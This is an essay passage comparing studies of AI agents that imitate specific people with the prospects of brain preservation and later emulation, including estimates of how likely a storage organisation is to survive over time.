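For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. On a standard social survey, the agents predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This score is higher than the agents' raw accuracy because it is divided by people's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent that matches 68% of that person's answers scores 85%.

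*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) later reported less favorable results after comparing people with their AI "twins" across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.2, which would account for about 4% of the variation between people. Detailed personal data helped the twins capture relative differences between people but did little to help them predict anyone's exact answers. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's.

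The two results are compatible, because a long interview makes it easier to infer the general attitudes measured in a social survey than to predict how someone will respond to an unfamiliar experiment. Fooling a friend over dinner may be easier than predicting choices, but neither study tested it. For the widower, a voice that sounds right and can retell the family stories might be enough, and better models will probably make it more convincing.

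An imitation won't be enough for someone who hopes to survive death, and it should not hold power of attorney when the evidence for it is a 0.2 correlation. Still, imitations could take much of the market for digital companions before emulations exist. They could also make the public suspicious of emulations. A court that had spent years rejecting claims made by imitations of the dead might be slow to believe the first real emulation.

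### Waiting in storage

Brain preservation makes a technology's arrival date matter less to people who die before it. A person who dies in 2035 can't use a technology that arrives in 2064 unless their brain keeps enough information until then. The length of the gap makes no difference to someone in storage, provided the storage lasts.

The preservation method most relevant to emulation pumps fixative through the blood vessels to lock the tissue in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain for long-term storage. In 2018 a team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's brain this way with its fine structure intact. The procedure kills the animal, and it works best when it starts before circulation stops. Most people who arrange to have their brains preserved have to die first, and the brain begins to deteriorate within minutes.

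Nobody knows whether a preserved brain's fine structure is enough to emulate it. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median chance of about 40% that someone could, in theory, make an emulation from that structure. If memory depends on molecules that the preservation chemicals wash out or disable, even a perfect wiring map will not recover it.

The organisation that stores the brain also has to survive. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has an 88% chance of lasting from 2035 to 2048 (Schons's optimistic date), but only a 40% chance of lasting to 2125 (the neuroscientists' median). Multiplying each by the 40% chance that the structure is enough gives about 35% and 16%. Both figures assume excellent preservation and leave out the chance that emulation never works or that nobody chooses to revive the person.

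Somebody would have to pay for the scan and the computer, perhaps from a trust that had been growing for decades. In 1994 Hanson thought many of the first emulations might be people already in storage, because researchers could experiment on their brains if the law allowed it. He advised such people to give explicit permission in advance. They would be agreeing to be emulated in the earliest attempts, when the learning rules were most likely to be wrong.
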